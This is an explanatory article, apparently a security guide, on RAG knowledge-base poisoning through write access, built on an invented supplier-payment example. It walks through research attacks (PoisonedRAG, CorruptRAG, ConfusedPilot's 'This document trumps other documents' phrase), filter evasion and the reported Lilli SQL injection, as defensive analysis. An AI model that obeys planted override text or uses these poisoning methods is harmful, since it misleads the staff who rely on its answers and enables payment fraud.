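# Write access to retrieval knowledge bases and how to limit poisoning through it

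## What a retrieval knowledge base is and what counts as writing to it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets an AI assistant answer from documents that were not part of its training. When a question comes in, a program searches a store of documents, copies the most relevant passages into a prompt, and passes the prompt to a large language model, which writes the answer. Companies use RAG so that an assistant can answer from their own travel rules, price lists and procedures. An assistant's knowledge base consists of the documents it can search and the index that a program builds from them.

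An organisation can correct a knowledge base in minutes without retraining the model, which is much of its appeal. This is also the security problem, because anyone who can change the knowledge base can change the answers without altering the model or entering a prompt. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone adds, alters or deletes content in a knowledge base so that later answers serve an attacker.

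The controls are easier to judge on a concrete case, so the example here is an invented company, with invented numbers, that has 2,000 employees and one internal assistant. Its knowledge base holds 1 million chunks, which are passages of documents that the system stores and retrieves as single units. The assistant retrieves five chunks for each question. People and programs change 400 documents a day. The assistant searches a live index, called the production index, and 120 identities have write access to it. An identity is a person's account, or the account or key that a program uses. Employees ask the assistant 200 questions a day about paying suppliers, and a wrong answer can send money to the wrong bank account.

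### One document on its way into the index

The invented company keeps a three-page procedure for changing a supplier's bank details in the finance folder on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing platform. Its most important instruction is for staff to phone the supplier on the number already on file before they enter a new account number.

This text enters the index through a process called ingestion. *Turning data into a knowledge base*, in AWS's manual for its Bedrock cloud service, lists four steps, and other products use similar steps under other names. First, a parser extracts the text from the file. A second program then cuts the text into chunks, so the three pages might become six chunks. An administrator can set the chunk size in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers also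 called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The example vector in AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work* begins 0.041, 0.056, −0.018. Finally, the system writes the vector to the index. The index also holds metadata (labels such as the date, the department or the people who may view the text) and a link to the original document.

Later edits to the procedure reach the index when the system syncs with SharePoint. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, a sync processes only documents added, modified or deleted since the last one, and with most vector stores the new version can take a few minutes to appear in searches. None of the four steps compares the text with anything outside it. If someone deletes the sentence about phoning the supplier, ingestion will store the new version and report success.

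### One question on its way to the model

A clerk in accounts types: "A supplier has emailed us new bank details. What do I do?" The embedding model turns her question into a vector too, and the index compares that vector with the vectors of the chunks. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

where $q$ is the question's vector and $c$ the chunk's. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Top-k retrieval then selects the $k$ chunks with the highest scores. The default in AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* is up to five chunks, the same $k$ as at the invented company. A program puts those five into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer.

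Suppose the six best chunks for the clerk's question score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.72. The first five go into the prompt. If somebody adds a chunk that scores 0.75, it takes fifth place and the one at 0.74 drops out. If somebody deletes the chunk at 0.84, the one at 0.72 moves up into the prompt. Selection depends only on rank, so the other 999,995 chunks don't directly affect the answer. An attacker therefore needs only a place in the top five for the questions that matter, not a large share of the store. A false chunk that ranked in the top five for every supplier question would be in 200 prompts a day at the invented company. The next section covers how attackers get that place and how often the model then follows the false text.

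### Where a change alters later answers

The simplest way to write to a knowledge base is to edit a source document and wait for the next sync. AWS offers connectors for SharePoint, Google Drive, the wiki software Confluence and several other stores, as well as a web crawler, which fetches pages from websites. Anyone who can edit a crawled page can write to the knowledge base, even if they don't work for the company that runs it.

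Changing the ingestion settings can do similar damage without altering any document. Suppose an administrator halves the chunk size. "Enter the new account number in the supplier record" may now land in one chunk and "but only after the phone call" in the next. If only the first chunk ranks in the top five, the clerk gets the instruction without its safeguard. This could easily happen by accident. Other such settings are the choice of parser and embedding model, the list of connected sources, and any custom code that transforms text during ingestion, which AWS lets customers run. The number of chunks per question and the search filters apply later, when someone asks a question, but they also determine what the model reads.

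Some systems also let a program write index entries directly. AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* describes a function that adds, updates or deletes indexed documents without a sync. For documents in S3, Amazon's file storage, those changes do not appear in the storage location, so a reviewer who checks only the files there would miss a false entry that the assistant uses in its answers. AWS warns that the next sync may overwrite such changes, but a false entry could lead to a fraudulent payment before then.

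Editing metadata is also a way to write to the knowledge base, and it is less visible because the document's text doesn't change. Searches can filter on metadata. If the invented company's assistant searches only chunks labeled "current", anyone who relabels the genuine procedure as "superseded" removes it from those searches, although its text is still in the index. For files in S3, the labels sit in a small separate file beside the document, and AWS can often merge new labels into the existing entries without processing the document again. For CSV files, that separate file can also control which columns go into the index. Customers cannot override a few fields that AWS reserves, including the one for a document's source address.

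Access labels are the metadata that determine who may see what. Changing them can cause harm either by widening the label on an unchecked draft, which makes it visible to everyone, or by narrowing the label on the correct procedure, which hides it from the people who need it.

Deletion is also a write. When a document is removed from its source, the next sync deletes it from the vector store, and retrieval returns the next-best chunks instead. If the document was the current version of a procedure, those chunks may come from a 2019 version that somebody forgot to archive. An attacker who deletes the current version adds no false text, so a scanner that looks for suspicious text won't detect the attack.

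So a list of the accounts with write permission on the index is incomplete. It should include every effective writer, meaning any identity that can change what the index returns, either directly or through a source, a setting or a grant of rights. An employee without write permission can still gain the ability to change a chunk if she can edit the list of writers or appoint the people who edit it. The 120 identities at the invented company are only those with write access to the index itself, so the editors of the SharePoint folders have to be added.

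### Why limits on reading do not stop a false document

Read control protects confidentiality by determining who may see a chunk, while write control determines who may change what the index returns. This protects integrity, meaning that the content is what its rightful owners put there. A person can have either right without the other. Most staff at the invented company should be able to read the bank-details procedure but not edit it, and an intruder can sometimes overwrite or delete a file without having permission to open it.

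Many RAG systems control read access with a permission filter. *RAG Authorization*, from the documentation of the open-source permission system OpenFGA, describes two ways to build one. With post-filtering, the program searches the index first, then checks whether the user may view each result and passes only the permitted documents to the model. With pre-filtering, the program first fetches the list of documents the user may view, then searches only those. A document can inherit its viewers from its folder, so anyone who can view the finance folder can view everything in it.

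Suppose an attacker with a stolen account saves a second document in the invented company's finance folder. It looks like an update to the procedure, but it allows staff to accept new bank details by email as long as the invoice number matches. When the clerk asks her question, the search returns three chunks from the genuine procedure and two from the false one. The filter then checks whether she may view each document. She may, because both are in the finance folder, so all five chunks go to the model. Pre-filtering gives the same result, since both documents are on her list of permitted documents before the search starts.

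The filter worked correctly here. It checks whether a user has the "viewer" relation to a document, not whether the document is true. Read control is still useful, because a false document that only the finance team may view can mislead only that team. But tightening the read rules wouldn't help much in this case, because the attacker wants to mislead the finance team, which pays the suppliers and needs that folder for its work.

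Research on RAG security has paid much more attention to poisoning the knowledge base than to protecting its integrity. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 studies by the point in the pipeline where an attack or a defence first acts. It treats knowledge base integrity as one layer of defence, and access control and confidentiality together as another. Of the 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 cover attacks that start by poisoning the knowledge base before retrieval. Of the 56 mainly about defences, 19 belong to the access-control and confidentiality layer and 4 to the integrity layer. These counts somewhat overstate the neglect of defences against poisoning. Another 33 defence papers cover methods that act during or after retrieval, and most of those try to detect or outvote false passages already in the store. Researchers also rarely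 write papers about ordinary database permissions, which are a large part of write control in practice. Even so, most of the RAG literature on access control is about who may read the knowledge base.

### Least privilege, two keys and separation of duties

By the mid-1970s, long before RAG, computer scientists had set down the main rules for granting write access on computers that many users shared.

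Least privilege means giving each identity only the rights its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For example, the account the assistant uses to search the index only needs to read, so it should not have write access. If a developer gives it an administrator's key for convenience, anyone who takes control of the assistant can rewrite the knowledge base. With a read-only key, an intruder can still see chunks they shouldn't, but can't change them. Least privilege also leaves investigators with fewer accounts and programs to examine when they find a false chunk.

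The two-key principle is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys. A single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. A knowledge base might apply the principle to the command that disconnects a whole data source and deletes its chunks. The system would run the command only after an engineer and the head of the department that owns the documents had each confirmed it from their own accounts.

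*Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines separation of duties as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse the system alone. Its example is that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. At the invented company, the principle would prevent an analyst who rewrites the bank-details procedure from also accepting the new version into the index.

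A company can enforce the separation of editing and approval statically or dynamically. Under a static rule, nobody who is an editor for finance documents may also be an approver for them. Under a dynamic rule, anyone on the team may edit or approve, but the system refuses an approval from the author of the change. The dynamic rule suits a small team better because it doesn't tie people to fixed roles. However, the system must reliably identify the author, so the rule fails if people share a login.

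Requiring both a proposal and an approval for each change doesn't guarantee that two people are involved. If one engineer's account can do both, or if one person has two accounts, a single attacker can still propose and approve a change. The invented company doesn't have this requirement yet, so any one of its 120 identities can put a chunk about supplier bank details into the production index without anyone else's approval.

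## How one stolen account can change the answers

A false chunk affects an answer only if the search retrieves it for the relevant question and the model then repeats its claim instead of the correct one. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to meet both conditions with five planted passages per question. A year later, other researchers succeeded with one. Someone with a stolen developer account may not need to plant anything, because the account can also edit, delete and relabel the legitimate text.

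### Getting retrieved and getting repeated

Zou and colleagues' retrieval condition requires the planted passage to be among the top k for the target question, which for the clerk's question means scoring above 0.74. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when the planted passage is the only one in its prompt. A passage that can't change the model's answer alone is unlikely to do so alongside legitimate passages, which are often in the prompt too.

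A planted passage has to be retrieved and then steer the model's answer, and it can easily do one without the other. On one public question set, Zou and colleagues planted passages that contained only the question. The search retrieved them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. When they optimised the text only to steer the model, the search never retrieved it, and the model gave the attacker's answer for 2%.

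Plain false statements did far better, succeeding for 57%, 69% and 100% of questions on three question sets, even though they weren't written to match the wording of the question. This makes sense, since a paragraph about changing a supplier's bank details is naturally close to a question about the same thing. An attacker who knows the company's business can probably meet the retrieval condition without knowing anything about embeddings.

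### From five planted passages to one

The full PoisonedRAG attack combines text that resembles the question with text that supports the false answer. Zou and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions (2.7 million passages from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million, also from Wikipedia) and MS MARCO (8.8 million from the web). They chose 100 factual questions from each dataset, used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. In the main version, the attacker could not read the knowledge base, run searches on it or query the assistant's model.

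Across eight models, the replies contained the attacker's answer for 88% to 99% of the questions. GPT-4's rates were 97%, 93% and 92% on the three question sets. A program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which slightly overstated the success rate. When people checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the models tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, have all long been superseded. The test also made the attack easier, since the system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five. On Natural Questions, the planted passages made up 96% of those retrieved. The model rarely saw text the attacker hadn't planted, so the experiment mainly showed that models repeat the only evidence they are given.

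CorruptRAG, an attack introduced by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, works without that advantage. It plants one passage per question, so up to four honest passages remain in the prompt. The planted passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, because language models tend to favour what looks like the latest information. On the same three question sets, CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions with four GPT models, the newest of which was GPT-4o mini, compared with 52% to 83% for a single PoisonedRAG passage.

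One poisoned passage can override four others partly because the four often don't contain the answer. When Zhang and colleagues looked at 50 questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. CorruptRAG's success rate also stayed about the same when they raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30.

A single planted passage doesn't always change the answer, though. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, planted PoisonedRAG-style passages in a system that retrieved 50 passages and used GPT-3.5-turbo. One planted passage per question never succeeded, while five succeeded for 66% of questions. So the number of passages an attacker needs depends on how they are written and how much legitimate text surrounds them.

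Attacks on somewhat newer models succeed less often, and their success rates vary much more. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used Confundo, an attack in which a specially trained model writes false passages that still work after chunking and paraphrasing. In their standard test, they planted one document and the system retrieved ten passages. The table shows the share of questions for which an undefended system endorsed the false claim.

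| Model | SciFact (scientific claims) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 43% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38% | 6% |

The low rates on Natural Questions are probably due in part to what the models learned in training. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an undefended system gave the right answer about plant tissue despite a poisoned passage that contradicted it. A model can't do that for the invented company's bank-details procedure, which is private and was never in its training data. The SciFact column therefore seems the better guide to the company's risk, although none of these studies tested private procedures.

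The figures are rough. DeepSeek-Chat's undefended rate on SciFact was 62%, 54% and 43% in three comparisons in the same paper. All three model families date from 2024, and the experiments used public question sets. The figures measure how well poisoning works once somebody can write to the store, not how often thieves gain that access in a real company.

### The supplier question with planted chunks

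At the invented company, the search returns five chunks for the clerk's question. Two contain the instruction to phone the supplier. One of these is from the procedure itself and scores 0.84, and the other is from a guide for new staff and scores 0.81. The remaining three are about invoice dates and payment terms.

An attacker now plants five chunks saying that staff may accept new bank details by email. They make up 0.0005% of the index. They score between 0.86 and 0.90, so they take all five places and push the genuine procedure down to sixth. As a result, the clerk's prompt doesn't mention a phone call, and the model receives nothing that contradicts the false rule.

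If the attacker plants only one chunk, scoring 0.86, it ranks first and the chunk at 0.74 drops out. Four honest chunks remain, but only the two that mention phoning compete with the false rule. The attacker can partly offset this two-to-one disadvantage by calling the phone check an old rule, as in the CorruptRAG attack.

| Place in the prompt | Before the attack | Five planted | One planted | One edited, one deleted |
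|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 (false) | 0.86 (false) | 0.83 (false) |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.89 (false) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.88 (false) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.87 (false) | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.86 (false) | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Even a weak attack could be expensive. Suppose 20 of the 200 daily questions about paying suppliers concern new bank details. If the model follows the false rule nine times in ten, 18 employees a day get the wrong instruction. If it follows the rule only one time in ten, two employees a day still get the wrong instruction, or ten in a working week, and the attacker may want only a single payment to the wrong account.

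### What write access adds to planting text

The attackers in PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG can only insert text. This reasonably describes a stranger who edits a Wikipedia page that a crawler will later fetch, but it understates what a thief can do with a developer's account that has write access to the index.

The last column of the table shows an attack that changes existing chunks instead of adding new ones. The attacker opens the chunk that scores 0.84 and replaces the sentence about phoning with one that accepts an email. Most of the words stay the same, so the score only drops to 0.83. The chunk also keeps the procedure's title, date and link to the original file. The attacker then deletes the staff guide chunk, which scores 0.81, and the chunk at 0.72 moves up to fill the gap. As in the five-chunk attack, the prompt now contains one false rule and nothing that contradicts it, but the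 index has one chunk fewer instead of five more.

Xu and colleagues list one attack of this kind, *The Silent Saboteur*, which edits relevant documents instead of adding new ones. But the standard tests have the attacker plant new passages, and developers of defences have mostly measured their work against those tests.

Deletion doesn't fit the two conditions, because there is no planted passage to retrieve. If the attacker deletes both chunks about phoning, the model may tell the clerk just to enter the new account number, because its prompt contains no instruction to phone. Marking the genuine procedure "superseded" can have the same effect. The attacker can also give a false version the label and department of an approved finance document.

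The account also removes much of the guesswork. In the main PoisonedRAG tests the attacker worked blind, but a thief with a developer's account can often search the index and look up which embedding model it uses. The thief can then type the clerk's question, see where the false chunk ranks, and adjust its wording until it comes first. Zou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the retriever's internal parameters, and found success rates of 74% to 99%. That is no clear improvement on the blind attack, which already succeeded at high rates. The extra knowledge matters more once a company installs a filter.

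### Filtering passages when the question arrives

Instead of changing 120 identities' rights, a company could filter the retrieved passages just before the model reads them. The filter would cover every source and work no matter whose account the attacker stole. Some filters have also performed very well in tests.

#### TRIS

Munir and colleagues' TRIS sits between the search and the model, and puts the retrieved passages through up to three checks:

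1. A second embedding model converts the passages into vectors again and sorts them into three groups by similarity. The filter keeps the largest group.
2. The filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards passages that overlap too closely, since PoisonedRAG passages usually repeat the question.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, then discards passages that strongly contradict its answer without evidence of a genuine update. By default the filter runs this check only when the other two disagree.

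TRIS cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. With TRIS, the system under attack answered 74%, 58% and 76% of questions correctly on the three datasets, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% when there was no attack and no filter.

Nearly all of this protection came from the second check, which alone brought the rate on Natural Questions down to 4%. An attacker can get around it by rewording the question. On average, 4.97 of the 5 reworded passages still reached the top 50, and the attack succeeded for 32% of questions with the first two checks running. Running the third check every time reduced that to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer.

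Attackers who knew the retriever's parameters also did much better. On Natural Questions, they succeeded on about 74% of questions without a defence, 53% with the first two checks, and 27.8% with the best combination of checks. An intruder who can inspect the system from a developer's account resembles this attacker more than the blind one that TRIS nearly stopped.

Two of TRIS's weaknesses matter most at the invented company. The company retrieves five chunks per question, and at that depth the grouping step failed in Munir and colleagues' tests, with attacks succeeding for 85% to 93% of questions. The company could fix this by retrieving 50 chunks, filtering them and passing on the best five. The third check is harder to fix because it compares the text with the model's memory, which doesn't include private procedures. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the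 model's training, this check abstained on all ten. The other two checks still removed all 30 planted passages, but the filter was built to catch passages of that kind.

TRIS doesn't cover poisoned training data, malicious users or attackers who control the model's weights. Munir and colleagues also haven't tested it against an attacker who knows which second embedding model it uses. Most of their tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by 2026.

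#### RAGuard

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, judge a passage by what happens when they take it away. The system answers the question once with all the retrieved passages, then once more without each passage in turn. With five passages this means six calls to the model before the final answer. Passage $i$ gets the score

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+0.5\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. A passage scores high if the answer depends on it or if it makes the model less certain. The filter discards the highest-scoring passage before the model writes its answer. RAGuard also trains the retriever to rank false passages lower, but that alone still left a success rate of 7.2% in the main test.

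No attack succeeded with the filter on, but attacks succeeded for only 3% to 10% of questions even without it. Kumar and colleagues used false rewrites of genuine passages and did not test PoisonedRAG. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions whose answers an attacker could have changed. The retriever was also weak. Even with no poison in the store, it ranked the right passage in the top five for only 28% of questions.

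The method can't detect several false passages that agree with each other. If the clerk's prompt contains five planted chunks, removing any one leaves four with the same false claim, so the answer doesn't change and no chunk stands out. Kumar and colleagues call this the central known weakness and propose removing passages one after another, but they have not yet measured whether that works.

The filter can also discard correct information. If only one legitimate chunk contains the instruction to phone the supplier, the answer depends heavily on that chunk, which gives it a high score. Kumar and colleagues report the same problem with harmless passages that contain a unique fact.

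They exclude several kinds of attack from their claims, including passages that carry instructions to the model, floods of irrelevant text, hidden triggers, manipulation of opinions and attacks that use the retriever's internals.

#### Cordon-MAS

Yu and colleagues observed that a model can detect a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. When they prompted DeepSeek-Chat to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text, the attack's success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. Their system, Cordon-MAS, therefore never passes the retrieved documents to the model that writes the answer.

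It splits the work among four roles, each played by a language model. An extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims. An auditor compares the claims and rejects risky ones. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and a synthesizer writes the answer from those claims alone. The auditor calculates the risk of a claim as

$$R=I(1-S)$$

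where $I$ is how much the claim changes the answer and $S$ is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. It rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65.

If the false rule about email has an influence of 0.8 and no other document supports it, its risk is 0.8 and the auditor rejects it. If the attacker plants a second document, so that half of the related claims agree, the risk falls to 0.4 and the auditor accepts the false rule. The auditor applies the same test to the correct rule about phoning, and may reject it for lack of support if it appears only in the official procedure, as important rules often do.

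In tests on five question sets, Cordon-MAS cut the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for the best competing defence. But when several planted documents supported each other, false claims got through the whole system in 63.3% of cases. CorruptRAG-style text in five documents per question also succeeded for 26% of SciFact questions, even after Yu and colleagues added a check on whether claims were plausible. Results also varied between samples, and one run on SciFact gave a success rate of 26.5% instead of 2%.

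The system also answered only 60% of questions when there was no poison, although its answers were correct more often than those of an undefended system. It costs 2.8 times as much to run and takes 2.2 times as long. Yu and colleagues did not test attacks that shift opinions or make the model invent things.

One suggested defense against planted documents that support each other is to use evidence from outside the text, such as provenance or labels showing which sources have authority. This is sensible, but a stolen account with write access to the index may be able to change those labels. The filter would then depend on the same write permissions the company had hoped to leave unchanged.

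### False text that looks ordinary

Many filters rely on poisoned passages looking unusual. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, based on their observation that PoisonedRAG passages have an unusually high density of words from the question and the false answer. A small language model drafts an answer from each passage. The filter then counts how often the passage uses words related to the question or the draft, and divides that count by the number of different words in the passage. It removes passages that score above a chosen threshold.

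The threshold is hard to set because legitimate text can be dense too. A procedure for changing a supplier's bank details will repeat "supplier" and "bank details" many times. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold can remove clean passages and a high one can let poisoned ones through, so they also built a version that combines several measures. But an attacker who rewrites one sentence of the genuine procedure keeps nearly all of its vocabulary, so a filter that accepted the original would probably accept the edited version.

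Looking for clumsy language doesn't work well either. Munir and colleagues note that text written by a language model is often more fluent than genuine web text. Looking for suspicious commands works only when the passage contains them. Zhang and colleagues tested a language-model detector that caught 95% of passages with explicit instructions. On the same question set, it caught 10% of CorruptRAG passages, which state a false fact without giving instructions.

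Xu and colleagues see this as a general mismatch between attacks and defences. Recent attacks use fluent text that fits the rest of the store, while many filters look for anomalies or rely on false passages being a minority. The researchers also found that few defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. A thief with a developer's account might gain that knowledge by reading the filter's settings.

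Filters of this kind also can't restore a chunk that the attacker has deleted. They may still be worth having against outsiders who can only add pages to a crawled website, but they are a poor substitute for controlling who can change the index.

Researchers have done little work on that control. Xu and colleagues counted 42 poisoning attacks and 4 integrity defences. Two of the defences trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, which helps only after the damage is done. The other two deal with provenance. *D-RAG* combines it with decentralised access control, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence.

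The survey also sorted studies by whether the attacker has a fixed list of targets. In 31 of the 64 attack studies, the attacker has no such list and tries, for example, to influence the answer to any future question on a topic. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies address this broader kind of attack, and both aim to prevent leaks of private information, not false answers. A company that wants to protect the answers to every question about supplier payments therefore has little tested research to draw on.

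Xu and colleagues recommend that future defences rely less on how a passage reads and more on where it came from and how it affects answers across many questions. At the invented company, a provenance record could show that a developer's account, not the finance team, had changed the bank-details procedure. This would help only if the stolen account could not also rewrite the record.

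## Listing every person, program and source that can write

The invented company can easily find the 120 identities with write access to its index on the index's permissions page. No single page lists the other effective writers. To find them, someone has to trace a chunk back from the clerk's prompt through its index entry, the program that wrote the entry, the document behind it, and the labels and settings that affected its rank. At each stage, they ask who could have changed the result.

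Asking the staff doesn't work as well. A finance manager asked to name everyone who can change the supplier procedures will think of her own team and perhaps the engineers. She probably won't think of the help-desk technician who can reset an engineer's password, or of a program that saves employees' searches in the same database as the chunks.

The list should record what each identity can change, how it got that access, who is responsible for it and when it last wrote anything. For each program, the list should also record every place that holds a copy of its key.

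### Accounts with direct access to the index

The permissions page at the invented company has only 31 entries: 27 program accounts and 4 groups. The groups contain 93 people, which makes 120 people and programs in total. Groups can contain other groups, so whoever makes the list has to expand them until only individual accounts remain.

One program account belongs to the ingestion program, and another to a backup job that can restore an old copy of the index over the current one. A third belongs to the assistant's web application, which saves chat histories and feedback in the same database as the chunks. Every employee can send text to that application. If it doesn't handle that text safely, some employees may be able to write to parts of the database they have no permission to change.

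### Lilli: a search log that may have allowed writing

*How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security start-up CodeWall, reports a flaw of this kind in Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. CodeWall says it directed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli on 28 February 2026 without giving it a login. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests. Twenty-two of them didn't require a login, and one of those wrote users' searches to a database.

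Each request to that endpoint contained field names and values. For example, a field named "query" might have the value "supplier bank details". The program put the values into reserved slots in a database command, where the database treats them as plain data. But it pasted the field names directly into the text of the command, so anyone who sent database code as a field name could change what the command did. This is called SQL injection, after the language used for such commands. The database's error messages repeated the field names, and the agent used these messages to work out the structure of the command in fifteen attempts, after which it began to receive live data.

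CodeWall claims that the agent gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours. It also reports that the agent found 3.68 million chunks and 95 configurations of models and system prompts (the standing instructions that tell a model how to answer). The prompts were in the same database, so CodeWall believes an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command and changed Lilli's answers for everyone.

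Outsiders can't check most of this. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that the firm fixed a vulnerability within hours, but not that anyone could write to the database. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Edward Kiledjian (2026) considers the vulnerability credible but notes that CodeWall published no payloads (the requests its agent sent), screenshots or other proof. He can't tell whether CodeWall's large numbers refer to records its agent retrieved or to row counts the agent inferred.

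The evidence is weakest for write access, which matters most for poisoning. CodeWall says only that an attacker could have poisoned advice and removed safeguards. It reports that the chunks were readable and doesn't claim that its agent altered any. Nobody has reported a malicious change to Lilli. McKinsey said that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised outsider had accessed client data or confidential client information. That finding covers only access to client information, so it doesn't settle whether someone could have rewritten a prompt.

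CodeWall also has a commercial interest, since it sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. Price told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended his post before publication. If so, he is less likely to have invented the main facts, but this is also his own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* adds no independent evidence on the write access, because it lists only CodeWall's post.

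Even so, the case is useful for an inventory because the design it describes is plausible and would be dangerous wherever it exists. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that prompts and retrieval settings are often ordinary database rows, and that anyone who can write to those rows can change the assistant's behaviour without releasing new code. The invented company should therefore find out, for each of its 27 program accounts, who can send requests to the program and what else the program's database contains. If an endpoint has no login, the inventory should include everyone who can reach it over the network.

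### The program that fills the index

The ingestion program has one account on the permissions page, but many people can change what that account writes. They include engineers who can add code to the program, administrators of the machine it runs on, and anyone who can edit its chunk size or list of sources. The build server, which installs new versions automatically, belongs on the list too. At the invented company, 45 identities can change the ingestion program in one of these ways, and 15 of them are not among the 120.

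Some of this software comes from outside the company. If the program uses an open-source parser, a malicious update to it would run with the ingestion account's rights. The company can't list everyone who contributes to the parser, but it can record the parser as an outside source of changes.

Other programs may process the text before or after the search, as several did in McKinsey's Lilli. In early 2025 Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told The Stack that the firm used OpenAI's embedding models and had GPT-4o generate metadata for its documents. After a search by meaning and keyword, a re-ranker from the AI company Cohere reordered the results, and McKinsey's own filter checked their relevance.

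The inventory needs an entry for each program that can affect the system's answers, such as a re-ranker. Suppose a company adds a re-ranker and an administrator sets it to favour recent documents. A note from last week could then outrank a supplier procedure that has needed no changes for three years. The administrator could change an answer this way without write access to any chunk.

### Everyone who can save a document

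Most of the people who can in effect write to a knowledge base are ordinary employees who can save a file in a connected folder. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines what such an employee could do to Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's own documents. The attacker only saves a document on the company drive and shares it with colleagues, without stealing an account or breaking into any software.

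The name refers to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a program that has it into doing it for them. Here the attacker can change what Copilot tells people about her colleagues' documents, even though she can't change the documents themselves.

In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' fictional company, a sales manager's report lists revenue increases of 65%, 25% and 35% in three regions. A saleswoman who wants the company to leave the area saves a similarly titled report that lists decreases of the same percentages. When the sales director asks Copilot about the figures, it gives both versions with a link to each. The researchers count this as a failed attack, because the director would probably notice the contradiction and question the false report.

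The attack began to work when the false document also contained a phrase such as "This document trumps other documents". Copilot then left out the genuine report. In another version, text in the document stopped Copilot from citing its sources, so the director couldn't trace the answer. A deleted document could also still affect answers in these tests, which are from 2024 and don't show how Copilot behaves today. But the attack starts with permission to save and share a file, which office workers still commonly have.

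The list of writers for any question has to include everyone who can save a document that the person asking may read. At the invented company, 640 identities can edit or add documents in the SharePoint folders and wiki pages that feed the knowledge base. Only 12 of them can edit the finance folder, but others can still affect the answer to the clerk's question because the search ranks chunks by similarity, regardless of department. For example, a marketing assistant who can't open the finance folder can save a page called "New process for supplier bank details" in a marketing folder and share it with the whole company. If the page scores 0.86, it comes first in the clerk's prompt.

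The number of people who can write to a knowledge base has no upper limit if it includes public pages. The invented company's crawler fetches a help forum run by the supplier of its accounting software, and anyone who registers there can post. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how such posts affect AI agents that search the live web and write reports. They simulated the posts by altering search results before the agents received them. When the search engine returned the targeted page, adding as few as 13 words to that page's search extract led 38% to 51% of reports to mention whatever the text promoted.

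Those rates don't carry over to a company index, because the agents ran many searches on the open web. Manipulation through public posts does happen, though. After early publicity about the research, a Reddit forum on medical supplements found that it was a target and changed its moderation practices.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov also object that RAG poisoning studies usually assume write access, which is often unrealistic for private or curated stores. The objection is fair for a store that a few librarians maintain, but much weaker for one that takes in folders with hundreds of editors. A company can't tell which kind it has until it lists every person, program and source that can write to the store.

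### Instructions and settings beside the documents

Some text reaches the model alongside the documents without being part of them. Security researchers at Noma Labs found a serious example in Context7, Upstash's service that gives AI coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Library owners could write advice for the assistants in a "Custom Rules" field, and Context7 delivered it unchanged through the same trusted channel as the documentation.

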